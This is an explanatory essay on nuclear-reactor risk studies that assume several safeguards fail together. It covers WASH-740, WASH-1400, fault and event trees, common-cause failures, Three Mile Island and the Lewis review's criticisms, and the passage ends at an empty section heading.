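# Risk studies that assume several safeguards fail together: what they show and what they do not

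## What a joint-failure scenario is and what it could be evidence of

A joint-failure scenario describes an accident in which two or more safeguards fail together. A safeguard is any system, barrier or procedure meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as a backup generator, the gastight building around a reactor, or a rule that a second person checks a valve. Engineers write these scenarios to learn how bad an accident could get and, where possible, to estimate how often one would happen. The method developed mostly in nuclear power, and companies that develop AI systems now publish comparable analyses of their models. Some people take these studies as evidence about real risk. Others accept the description of the accident but reject its estimated probability, and some critics think the studies mainly serve to reassure.

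The best-known early example is the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical possibilities and consequences of major accidents in large nuclear power plants* (1957), soon known by its document number, WASH-740. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the study for the Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power at the time. Congress was debating the Price-Anderson bill, under which the government would cover accident damage beyond what private insurers would take on, and wanted to know how large that damage could be. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the worst case as a sudden loss of coolant together with failure of both the emergency core cooling and the containment, the outer building meant to hold in radioactive material. Such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

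The Brookhaven group reached those figures by assuming a release. *Licensing Reform and Price-Anderson*, a chapter in an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, describes the calculation. The group imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts, about thirty miles from a major city, that had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. They then assumed how much would escape in each case. In the mildest case, all the fission products left the core but stayed inside the containment, and the group expected no injuries. In an intermediate case, the gases, the iodine and 1 percent of the strontium reached the open air, and the group estimated between 2 and 900 lethal exposures. In the worst case, half of all the fission products reached the open air.

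Even then, the estimated death toll ranged from zero to 3,400, because the group tried four kinds of weather and two sizes of particle. The famous figure of 3,400 therefore assumes that half the inventory gets into the air under the least favourable of the conditions tried.

A stipulated failure is one that an analyst assumes without deriving how likely it is, and the harm that follows from it is a conditional consequence. The figure of 3,400 deaths is a conditional consequence because it estimates the harm if the release occurs, without estimating how often that happens. The subtitle stated this condition, describing a study of consequences "if certain assumed accidents, theoretically possible but highly improbable, were to occur". Many readers remembered the number but not the condition. Nearly two decades later, *Time* judged that the example had probably caused more disaffection with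 nuclear plants than any other argument from critics.

On probability the Brookhaven group had much less to go on. Reactors had run since 1942 with a remarkable safety record, but the record was too short for statistics. One could in principle put a number on each thing that might cause or stop an accident and combine the numbers, except that nobody had dependable numbers for the parts. That left asking experts. Some of them thought such computations impossible, and others feared that a figure would suggest more knowledge than anyone had. A few were willing to give orders of magnitude, per reactor per year:

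- 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 for major core damage with no release outside the reactor vessel;
- 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for a significant release that the containment holds;
- 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion for a major release outside the containment.

The group warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". They also include an unstated guess about the containment building. An uncontained release is a hundred times rarer than a contained one in the most pessimistic estimates, and a hundred thousand times rarer in the most optimistic. The comparison is rough, since different experts may have given the estimates at the two ends, but it suggests that they differed about a thousandfold over how far to trust the building.

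The group also estimated an individual's risk, a step it called highly speculative. Using the most pessimistic probability for the worst accident, and assuming a hundred reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, it put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 50 million a year, against about 1 in 5,000 for a car accident. The reactor figure comes from multiplying 100 reactors by a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident per reactor each year and by 3,000 deaths, which gives three deaths a year in a country of about 170 million people. With the experts' most optimistic probability, the risk is ten thousand times smaller. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* says the study lacked a proper calculation of the probability, which is a fair criticism, though the group had said much the same.

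### The 1964–65 update

In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for Congress, asked whether it was time for a revision. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned that the same methods might give worse results for larger reactors (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400*). A member of the committee reasoned that new containment buildings and safety systems would produce a favourable answer.

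Pittman was right. The worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths, thirteen times the earlier figure. Wellock attributes the increase to larger power reactors, which produced more fission products. Adding a safeguard does not change a conditional consequence if the analyst then assumes that the safeguard fails.

The AEC then looked for a probability that would put the bad news in context, but the two NRC accounts differ on the estimates that followed. According to Wellock, a contractor called Planning Research Corporation used limited operating data to conclude that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Wellock also describes a separate "quasi-quantitative" estimate, based on judgement, failure data and system diagrams, of between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup> per reactor-year. Bartel attributes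 this second range to the contractor, which he calls Research Planning Corporation, and does not mention the 500-year figure. Bartel's booklet draws on a 2015 lecture that Wellock helped to give, and Wellock's later article is more detailed on this point, so it may well be more reliable.

Regardless of who produced each figure, 1 in 500 and 10<sup>-16</sup> differ by about thirteen orders of magnitude. Even 10<sup>-8</sup>, the pessimistic end of the lower range, means one accident in 100 million years. Wellock compares this to a reactor that has been running since the age of the dinosaurs. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update until a threatened lawsuit in 1973 persuaded its leaders that they had to. Bartel adds that the AEC already understood that the estimates were wrong partly because nobody knew how to estimate common-cause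 failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards.

### What assuming a failure is for

An analyst who writes "assume that the emergency cooling fails" may be doing one of several quite different jobs.

Ordinary reactor licensing uses the assumption to test a plant's design. The designer shows that the plant can cope with a design-basis accident, which is an event considered credible, such as a loss of outside power but not a meteor strike. Bartel's examples include a major rupture of the coolant boundary, the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a major coolant pump. Robert Budnitz, a reactor-safety specialist whom Bartel quotes, said that a design-basis accident "is not an accident at all", only something that could set one off.

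Designers combine these events with the single-failure rule. In outline, a safety system must still do its job after the event and the failure of any one of its own components, so plants have two pumps where one would do. According to Wellock, the AEC's 1965 draft design criteria applied the rule to the reactor protection system and to control-rod malfunctions. The 1967 draft defined it clearly and extended it to electric power, the removal of leftover heat, and the cooling of the core and the containment. Nobody has calculated how likely the event is, and the rule does not cover the loss of two whole safeguards together.

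The 1965 draft would have made an exception by also requiring the containment to hold even if another safeguard, the emergency cooling, failed completely. The 1967 draft softened this requirement to a "substantial margin".

WASH-740 belongs to a different tradition, worst-case analysis. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define a worst-case scenario as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible. The AEC's safeguards committee distinguished between conceivable and credible accidents. In answers that the NRC keeps on file, it described a "maximum conceivable accident", with catastrophic damage to the reactor, the greatest possible release of fission products, and failure of safeguards such as the containment. Its safety reviews were partly meant to establish whether an accident with such effects was credible at a given plant. If it was, the committee would regard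 the plant as unacceptable. The committee's treatment of the worst case therefore included a yes-or-no judgement about probability, without a number.

The remaining step is to calculate how often the whole scenario should happen. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the same committee, did this in 1969 for the failure of a scram, a reactor's emergency shutdown. Ordinary disturbances that required a shutdown happened about once a year at each plant, and Epler estimated that the shutdown system failed about once in every thousand times it was needed. Multiplying these rates gives about one failed scram per reactor every thousand years, so a country with 1,000 reactors could have one every year.

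General Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called that estimate "nonsense". Epler's figure had allowed for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

### Event trees and fault trees

Epler needed only one multiplication, but a real plant has thousands of safety components, which analysts track with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a pipe break or a loss of power, and runs forward, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one safeguard and runs backward to the smaller failures that would cause it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of emergency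 coolant pumps, which may fail because of a faulty control switch, too little power, or a valve that stays shut. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree. Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US missile program. According to Wellock, combining them with event trees was the key innovation of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear reactors.

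Suppose a hypothetical plant has an initiating event, a loss of normal cooling, 0.1 times a year on average. The first safeguard is an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough, and one power supply. Each pump fails one time in ten when called on (real pumps are much more reliable), and the power supply fails one time in a thousand. The fault tree for this safeguard has two routes to failure: both pumps fail, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or the power supply fails, with probability 0.001. The safeguard's total failure probability is about 0.011, since the overlap is too small to matter. The second safeguard, which cools the containment, has the same design with its own pumps, so taken alone it also fails with probability 0.011.

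Now run the event tree forward. The accident needs the initiating event and both failures:

0.1 per year × 0.011 × 0.011 ≈ 0.000012 per year

That is about once in 83,000 years, but the figure is wrong if the two safeguards share a power supply. The last branch should use the probability that the second safeguard fails *given that the first has already failed*, and the first failure makes it more likely that the power is out. Of every eleven failures of the first safeguard, one comes from the power supply, and then the second is certain to fail too. In the other ten, the second fails only if its own pumps do, which has a probability of 0.01. The conditional probability is therefore 1/11 + (10/11 × 0.01), which is 0.1, about nine times the stand-alone figure.

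| Path through the tree | Separate power supplies (per year) | Shared power supply (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| First safeguard works | 0.0989 | 0.0989 |
| First fails, second works | 0.00109 | 0.00099 |
| Both fail | 0.000012 | 0.00011 |

With the shared supply the accident comes about once in 9,000 years. Each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before, and the power supply still accounts for only a small part of its failures. In symbols, with *I* for the initiating event, λ for its yearly frequency, and *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> for the two failures, the frequency of the scenario is

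λ × P(*F*<sub>1</sub> given *I*) × P(*F*<sub>2</sub> given *I* and *F*<sub>1</sub>)

Each further safeguard multiplies the probability of the scenario by the chance that the safeguard fails, given everything that has already happened along the path, including the initiating event. For example, a storm that cuts the outside power may also flood the backup generators.

Safeguards can fail together because they share equipment, or because the accident itself damages the next safeguard. The Brookhaven group had noticed in 1957 that hot metal in a damaged core might react with water violently enough to rupture the containment. According to Wellock, reviewers of two large new reactors recognised in 1966 that a melting core might also get through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. If the cooling fails, the containment therefore faces a load that it would never otherwise meet. Alvin Weinberg,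 who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that this changed the argument for safety. Until then, one could say that the containment would hold and that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside. Now one had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable, which requires an estimate of its probability.

### What "risk" and "valid" mean here

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the field its usual vocabulary. They proposed that a risk analysis answers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it happened. Each scenario then has a description, a probability and a measure of damage, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets. They call the same set without the probabilities a hazard. Their example is the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great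 in a rowboat and small in the *Queen Elizabeth*. By this definition, the worst case in WASH-740 describes a hazard.

Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. For an accident that kills 3,400 people, at the experts' probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, the formula gives 0.034 deaths a year. That is the same as for a machine that kills one person every 29 years, and hardly anyone would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the whole curve of damage against probability, and then a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst is. Bartel still gives their three questions as the NRC's own way to define risk, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes the method as computing both the probability and the consequences of failure scenarios.

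Judging whether a study answers the three questions *well* is harder, because people can mean at least four things when they call a joint-failure study valid.

An analyst can check the accuracy of a probability for a common event by counting how often the event occurs, but for a rare event it is unclear even what the number should match. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. Aven (2010) describes how the triplet definition of risk covers both. In a unique situation, the probabilities are subjective. Where similar situations can recur, they are real but unknown frequencies, about which the analyst again has only degrees of belief. The AEC's staff faced this problem in practice around 1970, when they set an informal goal of 10<sup>-6</sup> for a major accident and 10<sup>-7</sup> for any single scenario. Wellock points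 out that confirming that a reactor met the scenario goal would have taken generations of operating experience.

Or they may mean that different analysts, given the same plant, arrive at similar answers. This is easier to test, and the early record is poor. General Electric defended an estimate of 1 in 400 trillion for a failed scram, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Most estimates that far apart have to be wrong. Agreement proves less, though, because two teams that both overlook the shared power supply in the example above will agree on 83,000 years and both be wrong by a factor of nine.

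A study also needs a complete list of scenarios, one that includes those that contribute to the real risk. Without it, the study can put the right frequency on every accident it describes and still give a total that is far too low, because it omits the accident that eventually happens. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who was worried only about the scenarios the study team hadn't thought of, and they concede that the critic has a valid point about risk analysis.

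Finally, a study may be valid in the sense that people decide better with it than without it. How far this depends on accuracy is contested. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports Stirling's (2007) view that risk assessment without strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. On that view, a study with bad numbers makes decisions worse. WASH-740 does not fit so general a rule well. Its probabilities were guesses, but Congress was deciding how much damage the government should promise to pay for, and the size of the largest plausible claim matters a good deal to that decision even if nobody knows the odds. The Price-Anderson bill set a limit of $500 million. The study's worst case was fourteen times that, and its authors refused to name an upper limit. The NRC history notes that this supported the AEC's earlier preference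 for unlimited coverage. Representative Chet Holifield used the same worst case to argue against the bill, because the government could end up liable for several billion dollars. The bill passed the House easily on a voice vote.

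## The case that these studies are evidence about risk

Engineers can count how often pumps jam, valves stick and the grid goes down, but they cannot measure the rate of an accident that has hardly ever happened. Defenders of joint-failure studies argue that a careful study can use those counts to estimate the rate of accidents that nobody has yet seen. Their main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars.

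An earlier attempt had failed at Hanford, where General Electric ran plutonium reactors for the government. Bartel describes a 1953 memorandum in which the company's statistics director there proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, examine each link and combine the results. Eight months later the company realised it could not get realistic numbers this way. It had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, its statisticians did not know the reactors, and its engineers did not know statistics. When Hanauer, the AEC adviser, recruited Rasmussen in 1972, Rasmussen warned him that the study's results might be quite inaccurate. Hanauer thought they might have to learn by trying.

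### How the study joined its trees

Rasmussen's team first planned to use only fault trees. These worked well for a single system but badly for an accident in which several safeguards affect one another, so the team added event trees to lay out the accidents.

A simplified example from the study begins with a large pipe break. The outcome then depends on electric power, the emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment. Each can work or fail, which gives sixteen paths, but only seven make physical sense. Without power, none of the other three works, and if the core cooling fails, the core melts and the containment eventually fails too.

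Pruning avoids the mistake of overlooking a shared power supply. If each of the four systems fails one time in a hundred, the chance of losing all four after a pipe break is at least one in a hundred, not one in 100 million.

The team continued each fault tree down to events for which data existed. For example, the safeguards lose power if either the alternating current or the direct current fails, because the direct current runs the controls that switch on the alternating current. If each fails one time in a thousand, the safeguards lose power about two times in a thousand. The team could not get most of the failure rates from a few hundred reactor-years of operation, so it also used data from wider industry, including fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. It raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam.

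The team applied all this to two plants. Surry Unit 1 has a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water from boiling, and Peach Bottom Unit 2 has a boiling water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor itself. The trees for Surry alone covered about 130,000 possible accident sequences.

### What the team found

The study's executive summary puts the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Engineers now usually call such a figure a core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, it means about a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

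Defenders can fairly say that this number made reactors look less safe, since it was fifty times the one in a million that people in the field had often quoted (the study's wording is "somewhat higher"). The estimated consequences were more reassuring. Rasmussen's team expected the most likely kind of core melt to kill less than one person in the short term and to do less than a million dollars of damage outside the plant. Its worst case, 3,300 early deaths, was close to the 3,400 in WASH-740, but the team now gave it a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

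The more useful results concern which accidents contributed most. Before the study, much of the effort in reactor safety had gone into the large pipe break. These are the team's central estimates for breaks at Surry, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| Size of the hole | Breaks per reactor-year | Core melts per reactor-year | Share of breaks that end in a melt |
|---|---|---|---|
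| More than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in a million | 3% |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in a million | 2% |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 in a million | 2% |

A small leak leaves the reactor at high pressure, so it requires different pumps than a large break does. The team found that the high-pressure equipment was not much more reliable than the low-pressure equipment. The smallest leaks were ten times as frequent as the large ones and had about the same protection, so they would cause about seven times as many melts. They accounted for about a third of Surry's total estimated melt probability of 60 in a million.

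Loss of outside power was another large contributor. After a shutdown, the fission products go on giving off heat, and a backup water supply called auxiliary feedwater helps to carry it away. The team estimated that a reactor loses outside power 0.2 times a year, that auxiliary feedwater then fails with a probability of 0.00015, and that the power stays off for more than an hour one time in five:

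0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year, or 6 in a million

The middle figure already includes a dependency. With outside power available, auxiliary feedwater would have only a 0.00004 probability of failing. Without outside power, its electric pumps depend on diesel generators, and the two reactors at Surry shared a diesel that could serve only one of them at a time. The plant needed auxiliary feedwater when outside power was lost, and the system was then almost four times as likely to fail.

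Pipe breaks added little to the risk at Peach Bottom. The main danger was that, during one of the ten or so shutdowns a plant has in an ordinary year, the reactor would fail to shut down quickly or the systems that remove leftover heat would fail.

Human error, together with testing and maintenance, contributed significantly to failure in roughly half of the safety systems. For instance, after a large break, operators had to realign the cooling system by hand once the first phase of cooling ended, and the estimated chance of failure at that step came largely from human error.

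The findings on common causes are more mixed. One system's failure often made others useless, which raised the probability of many accident sequences. Within a single system, though, one component or one mistake was often enough to cause failure. A shared cause that disables two redundant pumps adds little to the risk if a single valve can already stop both.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps in the secondary cooling loop of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut down, but the backup pumps failed because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Leftover heat raised the pressure until a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed, and coolant kept escaping. The operators ignored containment temperature alarms and turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of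 the core melted.

Bartel credits WASH-1400 with anticipating the accident in outline. A valve that sticks open is in effect a small leak, which Rasmussen's team had ranked above a large break. The team had also given weight to backup cooling failures and human error.

However, the trees for Surry did not include operators turning off pumps they need because they misread a meter. The operator in the realignment example above omits a necessary step, while the operators at Three Mile Island disabled equipment that was working. To include that kind of error in a tree, an analyst first has to imagine the false belief behind it. Bartel also warns against comparing the sequences directly, because Surry had a Westinghouse reactor and Three Mile Island had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor with different steam generators.

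Bartel seems too generous in adding that the study correctly predicted that the damage would be contained. According to the study's summary, the containment would eventually fail after a core melt, typically because the molten fuel would melt through the concrete floor, although most of the radioactivity would then stay in the soil. The team was right that a core melt need not become a public disaster, but its trees had no branch for the partial melt at Three Mile Island, where the fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. The trees included only no melt or a total melt, because the team could not calculate partial melting reliably.

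Robert Budnitz, who sat on the committee that reviewed the study for the NRC, said forty years later that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Three Mile Island fits the first claim only if sequences are described coarsely. The study included a small leak followed by loss of core cooling, but not what the operators did in that accident or why.

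### Probability as a statement of what analysts know

Defenders of the 1 in 20,000 figure describe it as a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, meaning a degree of belief about an unknown frequency, which an analyst can state as a range. This is their reply to the obvious objection that the figure is not based on a series of core melts. They point out that nobody offered it as a measured frequency.

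Rasmussen's team gave each component's failure rate a spread of possible values, with the highest usually 10 or 100 times the lowest, and in a few cases 1,000 times. A computer drew a value for each rate at random from its spread, calculated how likely the whole system was to fail, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of results. For core melt, the team gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, six times the central estimate. Read this way, the bound means that a true frequency above about 1 in 3,300 would have surprised the team, given what it knew about the components and the plants.

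Such poor data can give so narrow a range because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose an analyst multiplies three failure rates, each uncertain by a factor of ten either way. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 54 (10 to the power √3), not 1,000, because all three rates are unlikely to be far too low at once. But if the rates come from the same kind of factory, where conditions were easier than in a reactor, they may well all be too low, and the product could be too low by a factor of 1,000. The narrow range depends on the analysts' errors being independent, much as the accident probability depends on how independent the safeguards are.

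A degree of belief is also hard to refute, since no single accident contradicts it, but we can check whether people who make many such estimates are usually about right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study reports that predicted and observed failure rates agreed within a factor of about two for two reactor systems with enough operating data. It also cites A. E. Green, who managed a reliability service in England and had compared predictions with experience for some 50 system elements. Observed and predicted failures differed by no more than a factor of four.

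These successes make it hard to dismiss the fault trees as guesswork. But both comparisons are of single systems, which fail often enough that people can count the failures. The core-melt figure depends on several systems failing together, and neither comparison tests that part of the calculation.

### Ranking scenarios when the total is uncertain

Much of the practical case for these studies does not depend on their estimate of total risk. If every frequency in a study is ten times too low, the order of the scenarios stays the same, and so does the advice about which to fix first. Bartel writes that Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the project's staff, quickly used its study to examine the existing regulations and found some too strict and others inadequate.

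The best example in the study is a pair of valves at Surry, one behind the other, that separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency piping designed for only 600. If both valves failed, the pressure would almost certainly break the emergency system. That would drain the reactor, disable part of the emergency cooling and open a path to the outside that bypassed the containment. The team estimated the frequency of this event at about 4 in a million per year. It made up a small share of all core melts but dominated the large releases of radioactivity at that plant.

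One of the valves could fail open without anyone noticing, and the accident would then happen if the other failed too. The team calculated that testing each valve every month would make the accident about twenty times less likely.

The estimate of 4 in a million could be badly wrong without much effect on that advice. In a simple model, the accident's frequency is the rate at which one valve fails, times the rate at which the other fails, times the average time a failure stays hidden. Testing shortens only that hidden time. The two failure rates are the same with and without testing, so they cancel in the ratio of the two accident frequencies.

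Ranking can also show which estimates don't need to be precise. The team estimated that a reactor vessel would rupture once in 10 million years. Even a rate ten times higher would hardly have changed the result, because a rupture would have to be about a hundred times more likely to contribute significantly to the risk.

The argument is weaker when some scenarios have much worse data than others. The team had useful failure rates for equipment but sparse data on human error, so an accident that depends on operators could be ranked too low even if the equipment failures are in the right order. The ranking also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

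### How the regulator uses the studies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1994 report *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how the staff used PRA once it had become routine. They used it to judge how serious an actual event at a plant had been, estimate how much a proposed improvement would reduce risk, decide where to send inspectors, and review new reactor designs and waste repositories. According to the review, PRA is valuable because it brings structure to a problem and makes uncertainty explicit. Like Kaplan and Garrick, the review warns that a single aggregate figure for risk can mislead.

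An advisory committee had prompted the review in 1991 by complaining that the staff used PRA inconsistently. The committee wanted the agency to hire more people who knew PRA and statistics.

Policy then moved further towards PRA. Bartel quotes a 1995 statement in which the Commission called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its traditional rules. A 1998 guide covered how to use PRA when deciding on changes to the terms of a particular plant's licence. Some of WASH-1400's findings took a long time to become rules. The team had identified the loss of all alternating current as an important accident, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. In 2012 an NRC report proposed that the agency formally adopt a risk management framework, but by 2016 the NRC had taken no policy action on the proposal.

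Apostolakis (2004), in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, defends this mixed arrangement, arguing that decisions should be risk-informed, not risk-based. The engineering lessons from a risk study are always used alongside traditional safety requirements, and he argues that critics should judge them in that setting. For example, a plant that must have two pumps under the single-failure rule still has both if the PRA is wrong.

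That is a good answer when a study leads the regulator to add something, such as a monthly valve test, because an error then wastes some effort. It is less good when a study supports relaxing a requirement, because an underestimated frequency could lead the regulator to remove a protection that the plant needed. Studies may well be used this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted in 1994 that the reactor industry had been advocating PRA as a way to reduce unnecessary regulatory burdens.

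### What the defenders concede

Rasmussen's team wrote that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered all the accident sequences that contribute to public risk, but that its systematic search made a serious omission unlikely. It said the same of individual fault trees, since an analyst has to stop at some level and assume that whatever lies below it does not matter. Two analysts would probably draw different trees for the same system, though both could be correct.

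The team extended its results from two plants to 100 and thought this overstated the risk, because later plants had to meet stricter requirements. It admitted that differences between plants could affect the result. It left out sabotage because it could find no convincing way to estimate how likely an attack was. It was surprised that it could not confirm more fully that the two plants met their design requirements for earthquakes.

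Apostolakis adds that peer review is an essential part of a risk study, and so concedes that readers should not take one on trust. Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, and his co-authors object that this kind of defence depends on telling good risk assessments from bad ones, which they regard as something of a black art. The NRC issued a guide in 2004 to determining whether a PRA is technically adequate for a regulatory decision.

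## The case that the probabilities are not established

Some critics of joint-failure studies say that analysts combine so many pessimistic assumptions that the accident becomes absurd. Others say that the calculated probabilities are too low, or that nobody can tell whether they are. Both complaints can apply to the same study, because the study can exaggerate the harm from an accident and also underestimate how often it happens.

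### Worst cases that may be too bad

Rasmussen dismissed worst-case calculations as "far from reality". The objection applies to WASH-740 and to the 1982 siting study that Sandia National Laboratories did for the NRC, usually called CRAC-II after the computer program that calculated the consequences.

David Lochbaum, then the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes the Sandia team's method in *Failing the Grade* (2000). For each plant that was running or nearly finished, the team assumed that the core was damaged and the containment failed. It then estimated how much radioactive material could escape, where the local weather might carry it and how many people lived downwind. The peak estimates of early deaths, from the least favourable weather simulated, ranged from 700 for an accident at Hatch in Georgia to 100,000 at Salem in New Jersey,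 with 50,000 at Indian Point 3 in New York.

The NRC came to regard the 1982 figures as out of date and replaced them with its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, published in 2012. These covered Peach Bottom and Surry, the two plants that Rasmussen's team had studied. The Sandia team had assumed a large release, but the new analysts simulated how the accident would unfold, including how fast the fuel would heat up, when the containment would fail, and how many people would have left by then. They ran the scenarios with and without the extra emergency equipment that plants had acquired after the attacks of September 2001. Even without that equipment, the releases came later and were much smaller than the 1982 study had assumed, and the estimated risk of early death was close to zero.

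The finding that accidents unfold more slowly is a real correction, since it rests on decades of research into how fuel melts. But the analysts chose which accidents to simulate largely by calculated frequency, generally leaving out anything rarer than about one in a million per reactor-year, or one in 10 million if the release would bypass the containment. Accidents in which many safeguards fail at once typically get low calculated frequencies. Anyone who uses the 2012 results to argue that CRAC-II overstated the risk is therefore relying in part on the probabilities that other critics reject.

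People can also misuse the 1982 figures in the other direction. Lochbaum compares them with the NRC's safety goal, under which the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. Accidents killed 95,644 Americans in 1997, so he concludes that the goal would allow an accident that kills 100,000 people about once in a thousand years. But the goal, as he quotes it, limits the risk to the average individual near a plant. An accident that frequent would exceed that limit many times over for people living around Salem.

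### The Lewis review

The NRC itself commissioned the most important early criticism of the Reactor Safety Study. In July 1977 it set up a group of seven, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged event trees and fault trees a sound method and wanted the NRC to use them more. They thought the study they reviewed had made the discussion of reactor safety more rational and still gave the most complete single picture of accident probabilities. They complained that the NRC had done too little about the study's findings on small leaks and human error. The accident at Three Mile Island, which involved both, happened about six months later.

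Lewis and colleagues could not decide whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It might be too high because Rasmussen's team gave operators little credit for improvising and often chose cautious values for uncertain inputs, as regulators do. It might be too low because the team missed some scenarios and treated common causes poorly. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the team's uncertainty range, a factor of five, was too narrow, but they had no time to work out a better number.

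Part of the problem was that the team had sometimes derived a whole range of failure rates from a few data points. It had also left some uncertainties out of its final results, including those about control rods and some of the ways a containment can fail. And it had applied the results for two reactors to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump trip that made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely at Peach Bottom.

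The group considered some of the faults that critics had found less serious. The team had fitted almost all its data to log-normal curves, even where the data did not look log-normal, but the group thought this would make an estimate wrong by a factor of two or three at most. The group also did not object to expert judgement as such. It pointed out that experienced handicappers predict horse races well, and that the study's experts had judged only single steps in an accident, never the probability of a core melt as a whole.

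On common causes the group was much harsher. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would fail together, the team had taken the geometric mean of two extreme models, and the group wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". It preferred the way NRC staff had estimated the failure of the whole shutdown system. They counted one system found out of order in 659 reactor-years, a rate of about 0.0015 a year, and assumed that monthly tests would leave such a fault hidden for two weeks on average:

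0.0015 per year × 2/52 of a year ≈ 0.00006

That is a chance of about 1 in 17,000 that the system is out of order when it is needed, four to five times the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study.

A deeper problem was that the team allowed for common causes only within accident sequences it had already judged likely enough to matter. A fire or an earthquake could trigger a sequence that the team had discarded as improbable. The study concluded that fires and earthquakes add almost nothing to the overall risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced.

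The group also found that the team had treated failures with a shared cause as random. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because their common air supply ran out. The team used a formula for random failures to calculate how likely the valves were to have failed sooner, and got 63 percent. The group noted that, by the same formula, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank has a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

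Independent failures give warning before an accident. If an accident takes three of them, each with a chance of one in a hundred, the first two should occur together about a hundred times for every accident, and engineers can learn from those cases. A common cause can make all three safeguards fail together without any earlier partial failures. The group therefore advised the NRC to rely mainly on defending plants against the causes themselves, such as fires, floods and earthquakes.

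Its members disagreed about how much missing scenarios could add to the estimated risk. Nobody had found one since 1975 that would double it, and some members thought that any undiscovered ones would raise it by a small multiple at most. Others were uneasy, and one, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show that the total probability of a core melt in something as complex as a reactor was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. That limit was weak at the time, because 300 reactor-years without a melt could rule out a rate of one in 50 per reactor-year, but not one in 1,000.

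The group also criticised the study's executive summary, the part that most people read. It found the tone "soothing" and objected to the comparisons with car crashes and hurricanes, which counted early deaths but ignored the longer-term harm from radiation. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, though it did not give up the method. Budnitz signed the group's 1978 verdict that nobody could say whether the probabilities were high or low, but decades later he called them more or less right. His later judgement may be correct, but the group had no way of knowing that in 1978.

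### What the plant studies take for granted

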